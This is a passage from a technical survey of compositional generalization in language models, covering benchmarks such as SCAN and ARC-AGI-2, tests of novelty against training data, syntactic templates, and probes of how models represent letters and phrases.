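*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and later benchmarks tried to be more demanding. According to the survey *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024), COGS, by Kim and Linzen, covers a wider range of generalizations that is closer to natural language, and another benchmark, built on the Freebase knowledge base, includes a way to measure how much compositional generalization a given split requires. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) placed the commands in a grid world, where the meaning of "the small circle" depends on which other circles are present. Its baseline model scored 2.1 per cent on action sequences longer than those in training, and the corresponding problem in SCAN was also unsolved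 at the time.

### Later methods and models

Researchers solved SCAN within a few years. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) cites several systems that reached perfect accuracy by inferring grammar rules in symbolic form. These systems represent the parts explicitly, but only because their designers built them to.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a large language model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy on every SCAN split, including the one for longer sequences, with 14 examples in the prompt and no further training. Those examples amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of the data that earlier methods had used. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a problem into smaller ones, then solves them in order, using the earlier answers to build the later ones.

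This result bears directly on a model's own output because the model writes out the parts of the problem. But the examples in the prompt show how to divide a problem, so the experimenter supplies much of the segmentation. The model must still apply the same division to new commands and combine the pieces correctly.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) distinguishes between two learners in such experiments: the training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights, and the trained model, which learns a task from the examples in its prompt. A training procedure that cannot generalize compositionally may still produce a model that can. The model probably encountered many similar problems during training, so a combination that is new relative to the prompt may still be a familiar kind of problem.

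Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with meta-learning, training a network on a long series of small artificial languages. Each language has made-up words for colours and function words that repeat or rearrange the colours. The network receives 14 example phrases with their colour sequences and must translate new phrases, so it cannot succeed by remembering what a word meant in an earlier language. Many researchers took its high scores as an answer to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that networks that learn by association are not guaranteed to recombine known parts systematically.

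Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained such a network again and reached 95.2 per cent on the original benchmark. They then checked whether the benchmark's combinations were new. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a set of rule forms that had occurred together in training, 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and one contained an unfamiliar form. Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent for two-word phrases to 64.5 per cent for eight-word phrases, although training had included both lengths.

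The most telling experiment by Willkomm and colleagues used two function words. One, f, reverses the order of the two things it joins, and the other, g, keeps their order. The examples demonstrated both words, alone and combined, and the network could reproduce every example. The researchers then gave it phrases that chained the words in the pattern f, g, f. They also split each phrase into an inner and an outer part and tested the network on each separately, supplying the correct inner result for the outer part. The network got both parts right in 98.8 per cent of cases but never got a whole phrase right. About 80 per cent of its answers to whole phrases would have been correct if all three function words had been f.

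This is strong evidence that the network does not apply the two rules as the formula for f(x) describes. The failure involved familiar rule forms and lengths, so unfamiliar forms or lengths can't explain it. The network is small and learned only this kind of puzzle, and Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that how people would do on the same phrases is unknown. They suggest that large language models may have a similar weakness that the size of their training data hides, but the experiment doesn't test that.

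Large models' failures on a particular benchmark can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles, many of which combine several rules. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rules that turn one grid into the other, and applies them to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The early SCAN results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, but they still show that a network can score 98 per cent on new combinations of one type and 2 per cent on another.

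### Combinations that a model has not met before

Lake and Baroni controlled all of their networks' training data. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has this control over a model trained on a large part of the web. An experimenter can leave "clever spy" out of a prompt, but the phrase was probably in the model's training data. Xu and colleagues call this combination leakage. It makes success harder to interpret than failure, because a model may succeed by having already seen the combination, but that exposure would not explain a failure.

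One remedy is to invent the facts, so that no web page can contain the answers. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses 2,000 made-up entities with 20 relations each, which gives 40,000 facts. Training covers every fact, but it includes two-step questions (of the type "Where was Barack's wife born?") for only 95 per cent of them. The test consists of two-step questions about the remaining 5 per cent, so the model has to combine facts that appeared only separately in training. However, the results concern artificial data.

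Another remedy is to invent the roots of words. In Jean Berko's 1958 "wug test", a child who learns that a creature is called a wug has to say what two of them are called. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) adapts this test to language models, with examples from Turkish, which builds long words by adding one ending after another. An automatic procedure generates an invented root that has plausible spelling and takes the same endings as a real root, and the prompt defines the invented root as the real one. An English equivalent would be to tell a model that "plim" means "hope" and see whether it can build "plimlessly".

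The new word is certain to be a new combination, but its real counterpart may not be. A model could recall "hopelessly" from its training data and replace the root. This shortcut still requires the model to find where the root ends, so the test would be evidence of segmentation, but weaker evidence that the model can assemble the endings itself.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, tried to teach Llama-3-8B, a pretrained open model from Meta, ten grammatical transformations of whole sentences, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or a statement into a question. A label in the prompt specified the transformation. The training data included some pairs of transformations applied in sequence. They tested the model on two pairs that were not in the training data, although the individual transformations were.

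When trained with a method that adjusts only a small part of the network, the model performed 96.4 per cent of single transformations exactly but none of the new pairs. The zero on new pairs is not decisive, because the model also scored zero on pairs it had practised when it had to produce both steps unaided. In a fairer comparison, the prompt supplied the result of the first transformation, and the model completed 82.74 per cent of the practised pairs exactly but only 4.92 per cent of the new ones.

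Chen and colleagues also counted an answer as a partial match if at least 80 per cent of the words overlapped. By this measure, the model scored 87 per cent on practised pairs and 46 per cent on new ones. Partial matches are weak evidence of recombination, since "The exams were graded" and "Were the exams graded?" contain the same words, and a model that skipped the second transformation could still get credit. The training set had only about 500 examples of each pair, and the model is small by current standards. This training did not teach the model to recombine the transformations, but a larger model might be able to if they were described in plain English.

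### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues propose a test that withholds no data from the model. They ask the model to write a program that describes how the outputs arise from the inputs, and the program shows how the model divides the problem.

One task maps a four-letter string to a four-by-four grid. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which gives 16 strings, and each letter determines the contents of four cells. In the easiest version, the first letter determines the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. A program that uses this structure needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, whereas a program that doesn't can list all 16 strings with their complete grids.

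To compare programs, Xu and colleagues convert each one into a table of such entries. If entry z links n_z input letters to m_z output cells, the size of the table is the sum of all n_z + m_z. The eight-entry table has size 8 × (1 + 4) = 40, and the complete list has size 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each string for which the program produces the wrong grid adds 20, as though the program needed an extra entry to correct it. With L as the total, limited to the range from 40 to 320, the score is:

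C = 100 · (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

A program with the shortest table and one wrong grid has L = 60 and scores about 93.

In the easiest version, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.69 on average and DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.80, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 0. When each letter determined four cells at random places in the grid, no model scored above 10. When Xu and colleagues kept one row per letter but shuffled which letter went with which row, DeepSeek-R1 fell to 26.54, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 84.67 to 79.04. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

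Poor programming probably did not cause the low scores. When Xu and colleagues described the rules in words, the four models they checked wrote correct programs at least 98 per cent of the time. But a list of all 16 strings also reproduces the data, so a low score may partly reflect a preference for safe answers rather than an inability to find better ones.

Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary generalization test on the same task, putting 8 of the 16 strings in the prompt and withholding the rest. In a version where each letter determined a two-by-two block, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode predicted 86.67 per cent of the withheld grids correctly but scored only 1.90 for its programs. Across models, those that predicted better did not reliably write better programs. Stating how the parts combine and combining them correctly seem to be partly separate abilities, as with the models that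 could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it.

### Using parts in a fixed order

In CommonGen, a more everyday test of recombination, a model receives a few words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and has to use them all in a sensible sentence. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) adds the requirement that the words appear in the order given. Its 27,648 prompts combine 192 sets of four words, all 24 possible orders of each set, and six wordings of the instruction.

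The extra requirement prevents a model from relying on the most common sentence about dogs and frisbees. "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" contains all four words but puts "frisbee" before "throw". To keep the required order, a writer needs a different construction, such as "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee".

Sakai and colleagues tested 36 models. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, used all four words in 98.91 per cent of its sentences and put them in the right order in 74.44 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 53.34 per cent. Without the phrase "in the specified order" in the prompt, the Llama model's score for order was only 19 per cent, so it often changed its word order to follow the instruction. The phrase helped smaller models less, and some not at all. Models also tended to repeat sentences when the specified order changed, and only 76 per cent of the sentences from Google's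 Gemini Flash were distinct.

Success on this test shows that a model can fit the same words into different structures, but not when it determines the structure. The model might plan "thrown frisbee" before it starts the sentence, or it might generate "catch a" and only then work out how to fit "throw" in before "frisbee". Failures are also ambiguous, because a model may be able to write the required sentence but tend to produce a more natural one. The sentences were less natural in one respect when the prompt specified the order, since they were less predictable to another language model, GPT-2 XL.

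### Blending two ideas

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) studies the recombination of concepts. Its benchmark, KOMBINE, gives a model two randomly chosen things with no known relationship. In the blending task, the model must find an abstract description that fits both and then invent a concept that combines them.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 blended Adam Smith and bacteria into a new concept, a "market colony". It described both inputs as autonomous agents whose local signals create collective order without central control. Its answer lists the blend's properties and tags each with its source. "Specializes via division of labor" comes from Adam Smith, "coordinates through local signals" comes from both inputs, and "evolves its exchange protocols" is new. A blend gets the highest mark for integration if both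 inputs contribute, at least one property belongs to both, and at least one is new. The tags describe the parts of the output and their origins, which a score for the finished concept alone would not do.

Schapiro and colleagues asked 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to find a description that fit two different things and form a concept from it. On average, the models found a valid description in 43.4 per cent of cases. When they did, 97.1 per cent of the resulting concepts were coherent, so the models rarely had trouble combining properties. Their main difficulty was finding what the two things had in common. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis. The 75 people recruited online did worse than the models, giving valid descriptions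 in 12.8 per cent of cases.

When the three language models that judged the blends were unanimous, their verdict matched human judgement only 75 per cent of the time. The combinations also may not be new. In 37.3 per cent of the blends, at least two properties were nearly identical to those in another model's blend of the same inputs. These shared properties may come from associations that are common in the models' training data.

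### Two routes to one answer

Tests of new combinations are based on the assumption that a model that gets the whole right has combined the parts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) checked this assumption by looking at hidden states during two-step tasks, such as naming the year in which a book's author was born. If f maps a book to its author and g maps a person to their birth year, the answer for the book x is g(f(x)). The model has to write the year immediately, so the author's name never appears in the text.

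They first measured the compositionality gap, a term Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 for the share of cases in which a model gives a wrong final answer even though it can do each step correctly when asked about it separately. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent for the one with 405 billion, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion brought no improvement. Models allowed to write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, although the two also differ in other ways.

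Language models still struggle to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step, even in simple cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences: three giving people's birth years, three each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and a question asking when one of the others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50 per cent of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

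Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked at cases in which Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters got both steps and the final answer right. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into scores for the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. If the author's name scores highly in a middle layer and the year scores highly in a later one, the model appears to have gone through the intermediate result. These hidden states come from just before the model writes its answer, so the evidence concerns text it has not yet written.

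When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", the expected intermediate result was "authentic", which translates to "auténtico". In nearly all cases of this type, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even though the answers were correct. In 82 per cent of all cases, the signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong. Tasks with a stronger signal were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

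Which route the model took depended on how it represents the inputs and answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding a single fixed shift to the vector for each input would give the vector for its final answer. The better this worked for a task, the less evidence they found of an intermediate result (r² = 0.65). They suggest that training has made some two-step relations so familiar that the model treats them as one step, and that it goes through the parts only when it has no such shortcut. If so, a relation like "film to director's birth year" would be a single part for the model, even if a compositional generalization test counts it as two.

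The logit lens can miss information that a hidden state stores in some other form, so a missing signal does not prove that the model skipped the step. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method, and they report that interventions on the hidden states support their interpretation. A model can also answer wrongly when the intermediate result is visible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the correct intermediate result but the higher layers often did not use it. When Llama 3 correctly answers 1942 for *Cape Fear*, we can't tell from the year alone whether it ever represented Martin Scorsese.

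## Reuse of phrases and patterns in generated text

Tests with withheld combinations show what a model can do when it has to produce something new. Other researchers collect text that models write under more ordinary conditions, search the training data for its phrases and grammatical patterns, and compare it with human writing. This evidence comes almost entirely from finished text, and the measurements do not involve the model's hidden states.

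### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words or tokens. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) measured n-gram novelty, which Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, define as the share of n-grams in a generated text that do not occur in the training data:

novelty(n) = (n-grams in the output that are absent from the training data) / (all n-grams in the output)

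Suppose a model was trained on only two sentences, "The spy helped the clever painter" and "A novelist envied the clever poet", and then wrote "The spy helped the clever poet".

| n | n-grams in the output | New n-grams | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 ("helped the clever poet") | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A sentence can be new even when every two-word and three-word sequence in it is familiar, so measures of novelty depend heavily on n, the length of the sequences checked. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses lengths of 4, 5 and 6 words, because almost no shorter sequence is new and almost every longer one is. The results also need to be compared with human writing, since people repeat common phrases too.

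The best-known early measurement is RAVEN, from *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023). *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 produced new n-grams at about the same rate as human writers, and about 67 per cent of its sentences had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the number of possible structures grows quickly with sentence length, so an ordinary long sentence can easily have a new one. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that errors create novelty, since a string such as "the dog are barking" is probably not in the training data. However, they note that GPT-2's new text was generally syntactically correct, although it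 was often factually wrong.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested later models from the OLMo and Pythia families, whose training data is public. The models wrote story endings, lines of poetry, and solutions to practical problems that require improvising with ordinary objects, from 250 prompts per task. The study used reference texts from the task datasets to represent average human writing. The table shows the share of 5-grams that do not occur in OLMo's training data.

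| Text | Poetry | Practical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 35.8% | 60.1% |
| OLMo-7B (base model) | 41.3% | 52.0% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 70.5% | 55.9% |

The models' poetry was more novel than the reference poetry, but their problem-solving text was less novel than the references. The reference poetry may have scored low because some of its lines appear on web pages in the training data. More novel text was not necessarily better. GPT-4o gave the base model's poetry a quality score of 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for the references. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, kept increasing n-gram novelty even after it began to damage the text.

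### Searching trillions of tokens

Checking every phrase of an output against a modern training set requires an index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses one that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would belong in the list and checks its two neighbours. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. In a Tolkien-style story, the program traced the words "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. A common phrase could have come from many documents, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the output.

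Barmina and colleagues applied the same procedure to OLMo 3 32B, a newer base model, and about 6 trillion tokens of its training data. They prompted it with everyday sentences that were not in the data and generated up to 256 tokens per prompt. The longest copied passage in each output averaged 15.1 tokens, or 17.7 when the prompts were closer to the training documents. Fewer than 1 per cent of the outputs from everyday sentences contained a copied passage of 50 tokens or more.

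Some matches with the training data occur by chance, and even the prompts contained matches averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens. The prompts are single sentences, which leave less room for a long match, so the difference between 8 and 15 tokens overstates how much the model copies. Copying also depends on the prompt. When OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt, 41.4 per cent of its outputs contained a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, mostly from coding exercises and other code. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, so assistants may behave differently.

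The evidence on how post-training affects copying is conflicting. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) searched 900 million web documents for the phrases in a text. For each of a range of phrase lengths, they measured the share of words that are not part of any matching phrase at least that long, then added these shares to get a "creativity index". Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2 per cent higher than language models on average, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30.1 per cent. Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite effect in the one pair of base and post-trained models they compared. They suggest that the reference text could explain the discrepancy, since they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection.

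Exact matching also treats a paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, instead convert passages into vectors that reflect their meaning. For an output y and training documents d, with φ as the conversion, they define novelty as the distance to the nearest document:

novelty(y) = minimum over all d of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

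Davydov and colleagues divide an output's similarity to the training data by the median similarity for comparable human text, so a score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as the median human text. They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, small open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. When continuing human-written documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Post-trained versions gave answers further from the training data, even when only correct answers were counted. But one example shows that errors are hard to exclude. Asked about swallowing gum, the base version of SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful (a score of 4.88), while the post-trained version warned of a blocked digestive system (0.51). The test counted both answers as correct, although they conflict.

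Human readers can judge whether a new combination works. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who read fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages by language models. They measured the novelty of an expression by how improbable its words are according to a simple lookup in the training data:

P(next word) = count(longest familiar ending + next word) / count(longest familiar ending)

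The "longest familiar ending" is the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that also occurs in the training data. Expressions with improbable words count as novel. In about 91 per cent of ratings in the most novel quarter, the writers did not judge the expression to be creative (original, sensible and suited to its context). In text by two OLMo models, more novel expressions were also less likely to fit their context, whereas human fiction showed no such relationship. Some of the models' new combinations are therefore failures to combine words well. Stronger models produce such failures too. For example, GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was rated as not fitting its passage.

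### Repeated grammatical patterns

A text can follow a familiar grammatical pattern even when its wording is new. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labelled every word with its part of speech and searched for frequent sequences of labels, which they call syntactic templates. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a" but have the same template: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

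One study compared summaries by several models with human-written ones. It measured the percentage of summaries that contained at least one common six-word template, and the number of templates per 1,000 words.

| Writer | Film reviews | News | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 46.4% (40) | 36.0% (13) | 83.3% (49) |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% (41) | 91.2% (25) | 74.0% (30) |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% (151) | 83.2% (24) | 99.5% (30) |
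| GPT-4o | 98.2% (41) | 91.0% (26) | 95.7% (11) |

The percentages are far higher for the models than for people, partly because longer summaries have more chances to contain a template. Per 1,000 words, OLMo-7B and GPT-4o used templates about as often as humans did when summarising film reviews, about twice as often for news, and less often for medical evidence.

Shaib and colleagues also checked OLMo's templates against the 50,000 most common six-label sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of its training data. They found 75 per cent of the templates there, compared with 34 per cent of other sequences drawn at random. Part of this gap is expected, because templates are frequent by definition and patterns frequent in one body of English tend to be frequent in another. OLMo's predictions during training are more informative. By the first saved checkpoint, after only 4 billion tokens, it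 already predicted text in these templates better than other text. It therefore learned the patterns early in pre-training, not when developers turned it into an assistant.

Some stock phrases seem to have a different origin. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in a large collection of English text by language models. The phrase is common mainly in post-trained models and rare or absent in base models. One plausible explanation is that developers train assistants on text by other models, which spreads such phrases between models.

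Post-training may also narrow the range of grammatical constructions. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles and analysed the results with a detailed hand-built grammar of English. They measured diversity with the Shannon index, where pᵢ is the share of all constructions that belong to type i:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

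The index is higher when a text uses more types of construction and uses them more evenly. The newspaper's own paragraphs were more diverse than those of any model, and their diversity barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Post-trained models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were less diverse than the base models of 2023. The newer models also differed in size and training data and were given different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

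Models can also pick up grammatical patterns from the person they are talking to. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied dialogues in which 16 Llama and Gemma models had replaced one of the human speakers. Eberstadt used a parser to break each turn into grammar rules, such as S → NP VP (a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase), and counted how many rules from the human turn recurred in the reply. Every model shared more rules with the turn it was answering than with a turn from an unrelated conversation, though a shared topic could explain some of this.

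All eight post-trained models also reused more rules than the humans they had replaced, but their replies contained more grammatical structure and so had more opportunities for overlap. When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in the reply constant, the post-trained models no longer reused more than people did, and their odds of reusing a rule were about 40 per cent lower than those of their base versions. A simple count would therefore have misidentified which models are more inclined to reuse structure.

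### From text to representation

When a model repeats a phrase, or writes a program that calls the same function twice, this does not prove that it reused an internal representation, and no other property of the text can prove it either. If two networks computed the same next-token probabilities after every possible opening, nobody could tell their outputs apart, even if one represented phrases and the other did not.

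Repeated templates could come from a stored grammatical frame that the model fills with different words, or from copying with small changes. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the beginnings of passages that appeared often in its training data. It continued 5.3 per cent of them word for word, and 6.4 per cent with the same sequence of parts of speech. In one of the inexact copies, "account owner" became "account proprietor". A model filling a slot in a stored frame would produce this change, but so would one that recalls the passage and sometimes chooses a synonym.

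New combinations are just as ambiguous, because local statistics can produce them. Saakyan and colleagues' lookup formula is a useful rival explanation because a program could use it to write text without representing any phrases. Suppose its training data were "The spy who admired the painter left" and "The poets help the painter". After "The spy who admired the poets", the longest ending found in the data is "the poets", and the only word that follows it there is "help". The program would write "The spy who admired the poets help the painter", a new sentence with the wrong verb, even though every word pair in it is in the data. It would never produce the correct verb, "helps", because the pair "poets helps" is not in the data.

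Correct subject-verb agreement across a new structure therefore narrows the possible explanations, especially when many words separate the subject from its verb and those words are also new. Copying or looking up short phrases does not explain regular success in such cases. GPT-2's new sentences were generally grammatical, which is some evidence against those explanations, but most sentences contain few difficult cases of agreement, so the overall rate is weaker evidence than results on the difficult cases alone. Even perfect agreement would not show that the model represents the whole sentence as nested phrases, because a network could succeed by tracking only whether the coming verb should be singular.

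New words are another useful case, because a model can't have copied a word that did not exist. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of AI speakers conversed in Korean in situations that called for a new word. When given a concrete social setting and reminded that words can be formed, commercial models from 2025 and 2026 coined one in 65 to 100 per cent of sessions. GPT-4o and one other model did so in 20 to 29 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. The coined words combined the same kinds of material as words coined by people, but differed in length and in the order of their parts. When tested on new words already in use, models had the most trouble with colloquial ones, half of which are blends and abbreviations that leave out pieces of the original words. This suggests that models rely on visible parts to work out what a word means.

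The meaning of a coined word should also follow from its parts. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) measures this by comparing the definition of a new compound with the definitions of the words in it. Of the models tested, GPT-4o produced the most coherent compounds when it could coin words freely. However, a model that writes both the word and its definition can score well by coining the word first and then basing the definition on its parts.

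A language model can form a correct new word in more than one way. To turn an invented adjective into a noun, it could apply a rule that links the adjective's ending to "-ity" or "-ness", or it could work by analogy with the most similar adjectives it has seen. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) fits a separate model of each mechanism to the language model's training data, then compares their predictions for unfamiliar adjectives with the language model's choices. The results favour analogy, which earlier work had found sufficient to explain how people choose between the same two endings.

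## Probes for letters and phrases in hidden states

Finished text can't show how a network represents the text's parts, so researchers also look for those parts in the hidden states, usually with probes. Nearly all of this work uses text supplied to the model, but some of the spelling experiments record hidden states just before the model writes its next letter.

### Training and checking a probe

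Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states encode how many times "p" occurs in a word. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested this with linear probes, which are about the simplest kind. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, which gives one score for each possible count, and its prediction is the count with the highest score:

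z = W · h

Training adjusts W until the predictions match the correct counts as often as possible, and does not change the language model. Datta and colleagues trained a probe for each letter and layer on 70 per cent of their words, used 15 per cent to decide when to stop training, and measured accuracy on the remaining 15 per cent.

High accuracy can mislead because the probe may have learned the task itself. With enough parameters, it could memorise which words contain a "p" and use the hidden state only to identify the word. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them, since they have nothing to do with the language model. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on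 the real property, its accuracy on that property is weak evidence that the hidden states represent it.

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks because no word in their test set appeared in training, so memorising words would not help. But a probe can also succeed on new words by using a feature correlated with the property being tested. For example, longer words are more likely to contain any given letter. Sato and Sasano (2026) measured the effect of length in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* Their probes predicted whether a token contains a particular letter, on balanced data where guessing would score 50 per cent. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the probes scored 88.0 per cent on randomly chosen tokens and 84.0 per cent when tokens with and without the letter had the same distribution of lengths. Most of the accuracy above chance remained, but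 without matching lengths, the experiment would have overstated how well the model represents letters.

Even if a probe passes all such checks, the model may not use the information the probe detects, as Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with entropy showed.

### Spelling a word and naming its third letter

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how models spell, using lowercase tokens of at least five letters that start a word. They kept each token whole so that token boundaries would not reveal any letters. Llama-3-8B has 19,724 such tokens. Given three worked examples and asked to write out each token letter by letter, it spelled 94.41 per cent correctly. Amber-6.7B, the weakest of the four models tested, spelled 58.86 per cent correctly.

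Hiraoka and Inui first looked for the letters in the embeddings. An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before the first layer, so it is the same in every context. They trained a separate probe for each of the first five letter positions. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter with over 80 per cent accuracy but were less accurate for each later letter. In Amber, the probes were much less accurate even for the first letter.

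A linear probe could not extract the letters, so Hiraoka and Inui used small three-layer neural networks, which can learn more of the task themselves. They tested the probes on tokens held out from training but did not report a control with random labels. Held-out tokens are only a partial safeguard, because if "print" is in the training set and "printed" is in the test set, a probe can get the first letters right by recognising that the two tokens are forms of the same word.

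For the layers above the embedding, they probed a different position, so these results are evidence about text the model has not yet written. When the model is spelling "token" and has written "t o", the probe receives the hidden state of "o" and has to predict "k". Its accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped, and then rose sharply, about 45 per cent of the way through the network in Llama-3-8B. By the last layer, the probe did about as well as the model itself, which is expected because the model computes its next token from that hidden state.

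In three of the four models, the rise in probe accuracy came in the layer that attended most to the token being spelled, which suggests that the model retrieves the letter there. The moderate accuracy in early layers is harder to interpret, because the probe's input is the hidden state of the previous letter, and some letters are much more likely than others to follow a "q", for example. A simple baseline that predicts each letter from the preceding ones would show how much of the accuracy this explains, but Hiraoka and Inui do not report one.

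They did intervene on Llama-3-8B, switching off the 100 neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) that contributed most to the correct letter at each letter position. Removing the neurons for the first two positions lowered accuracy only a little, while removing those for later positions lowered it more. The model therefore seems to use these neurons for spelling, although removing 100 random neurons would have been a useful comparison.

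Hiraoka and Inui also cite earlier studies in which models that could spell a word often failed to name the letter at a given position. Their results suggest why. When a model spells "token", each letter it writes becomes part of its input, so after "t o" it can use both the token and those letters to find the next one. If someone asks for the third letter directly, the model has to find "k" without the earlier letters, in a single pass through the network, starting from an embedding that encodes later letters poorly. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling is a learned task that depends on context.

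### How a model learns letters it never sees

A model receives tokens as numbers, so it is puzzling that embeddings contain information about letters. To find out why, Sato and Sasano trained a small model, nanoGPT, on about 10 billion tokens of web text and on two altered versions of it. In the first, they replaced each token with a fixed random string ("she" might always become "wij"), which removes any link between a word's spelling and its meaning. In the second, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which leaves word length as the only regularity. They trained on each text with byte-pair encoding and again with whole words as tokens. The table shows how accurately a probe could tell whether a token contains a given letter (chance is 50 per cent).

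| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letter at every position | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Sato and Sasano had expected about 50 per cent accuracy on the text with random letters. The 58.2 per cent must come from the tokenizer, since nothing else in that text is regular. Byte-pair encoding merges some pairs of letters before others. If it merges "b" and "c" early, a token that ends in "b" will rarely come right before one that starts with "c", because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. The order of tokens therefore carries traces of their spelling. To confirm this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with artificial merge rules, which gave 62.4 per cent on random letters. They then erased the traces by replacing the tokens with random ones of the same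 length, and accuracy fell to 50.1 per cent.

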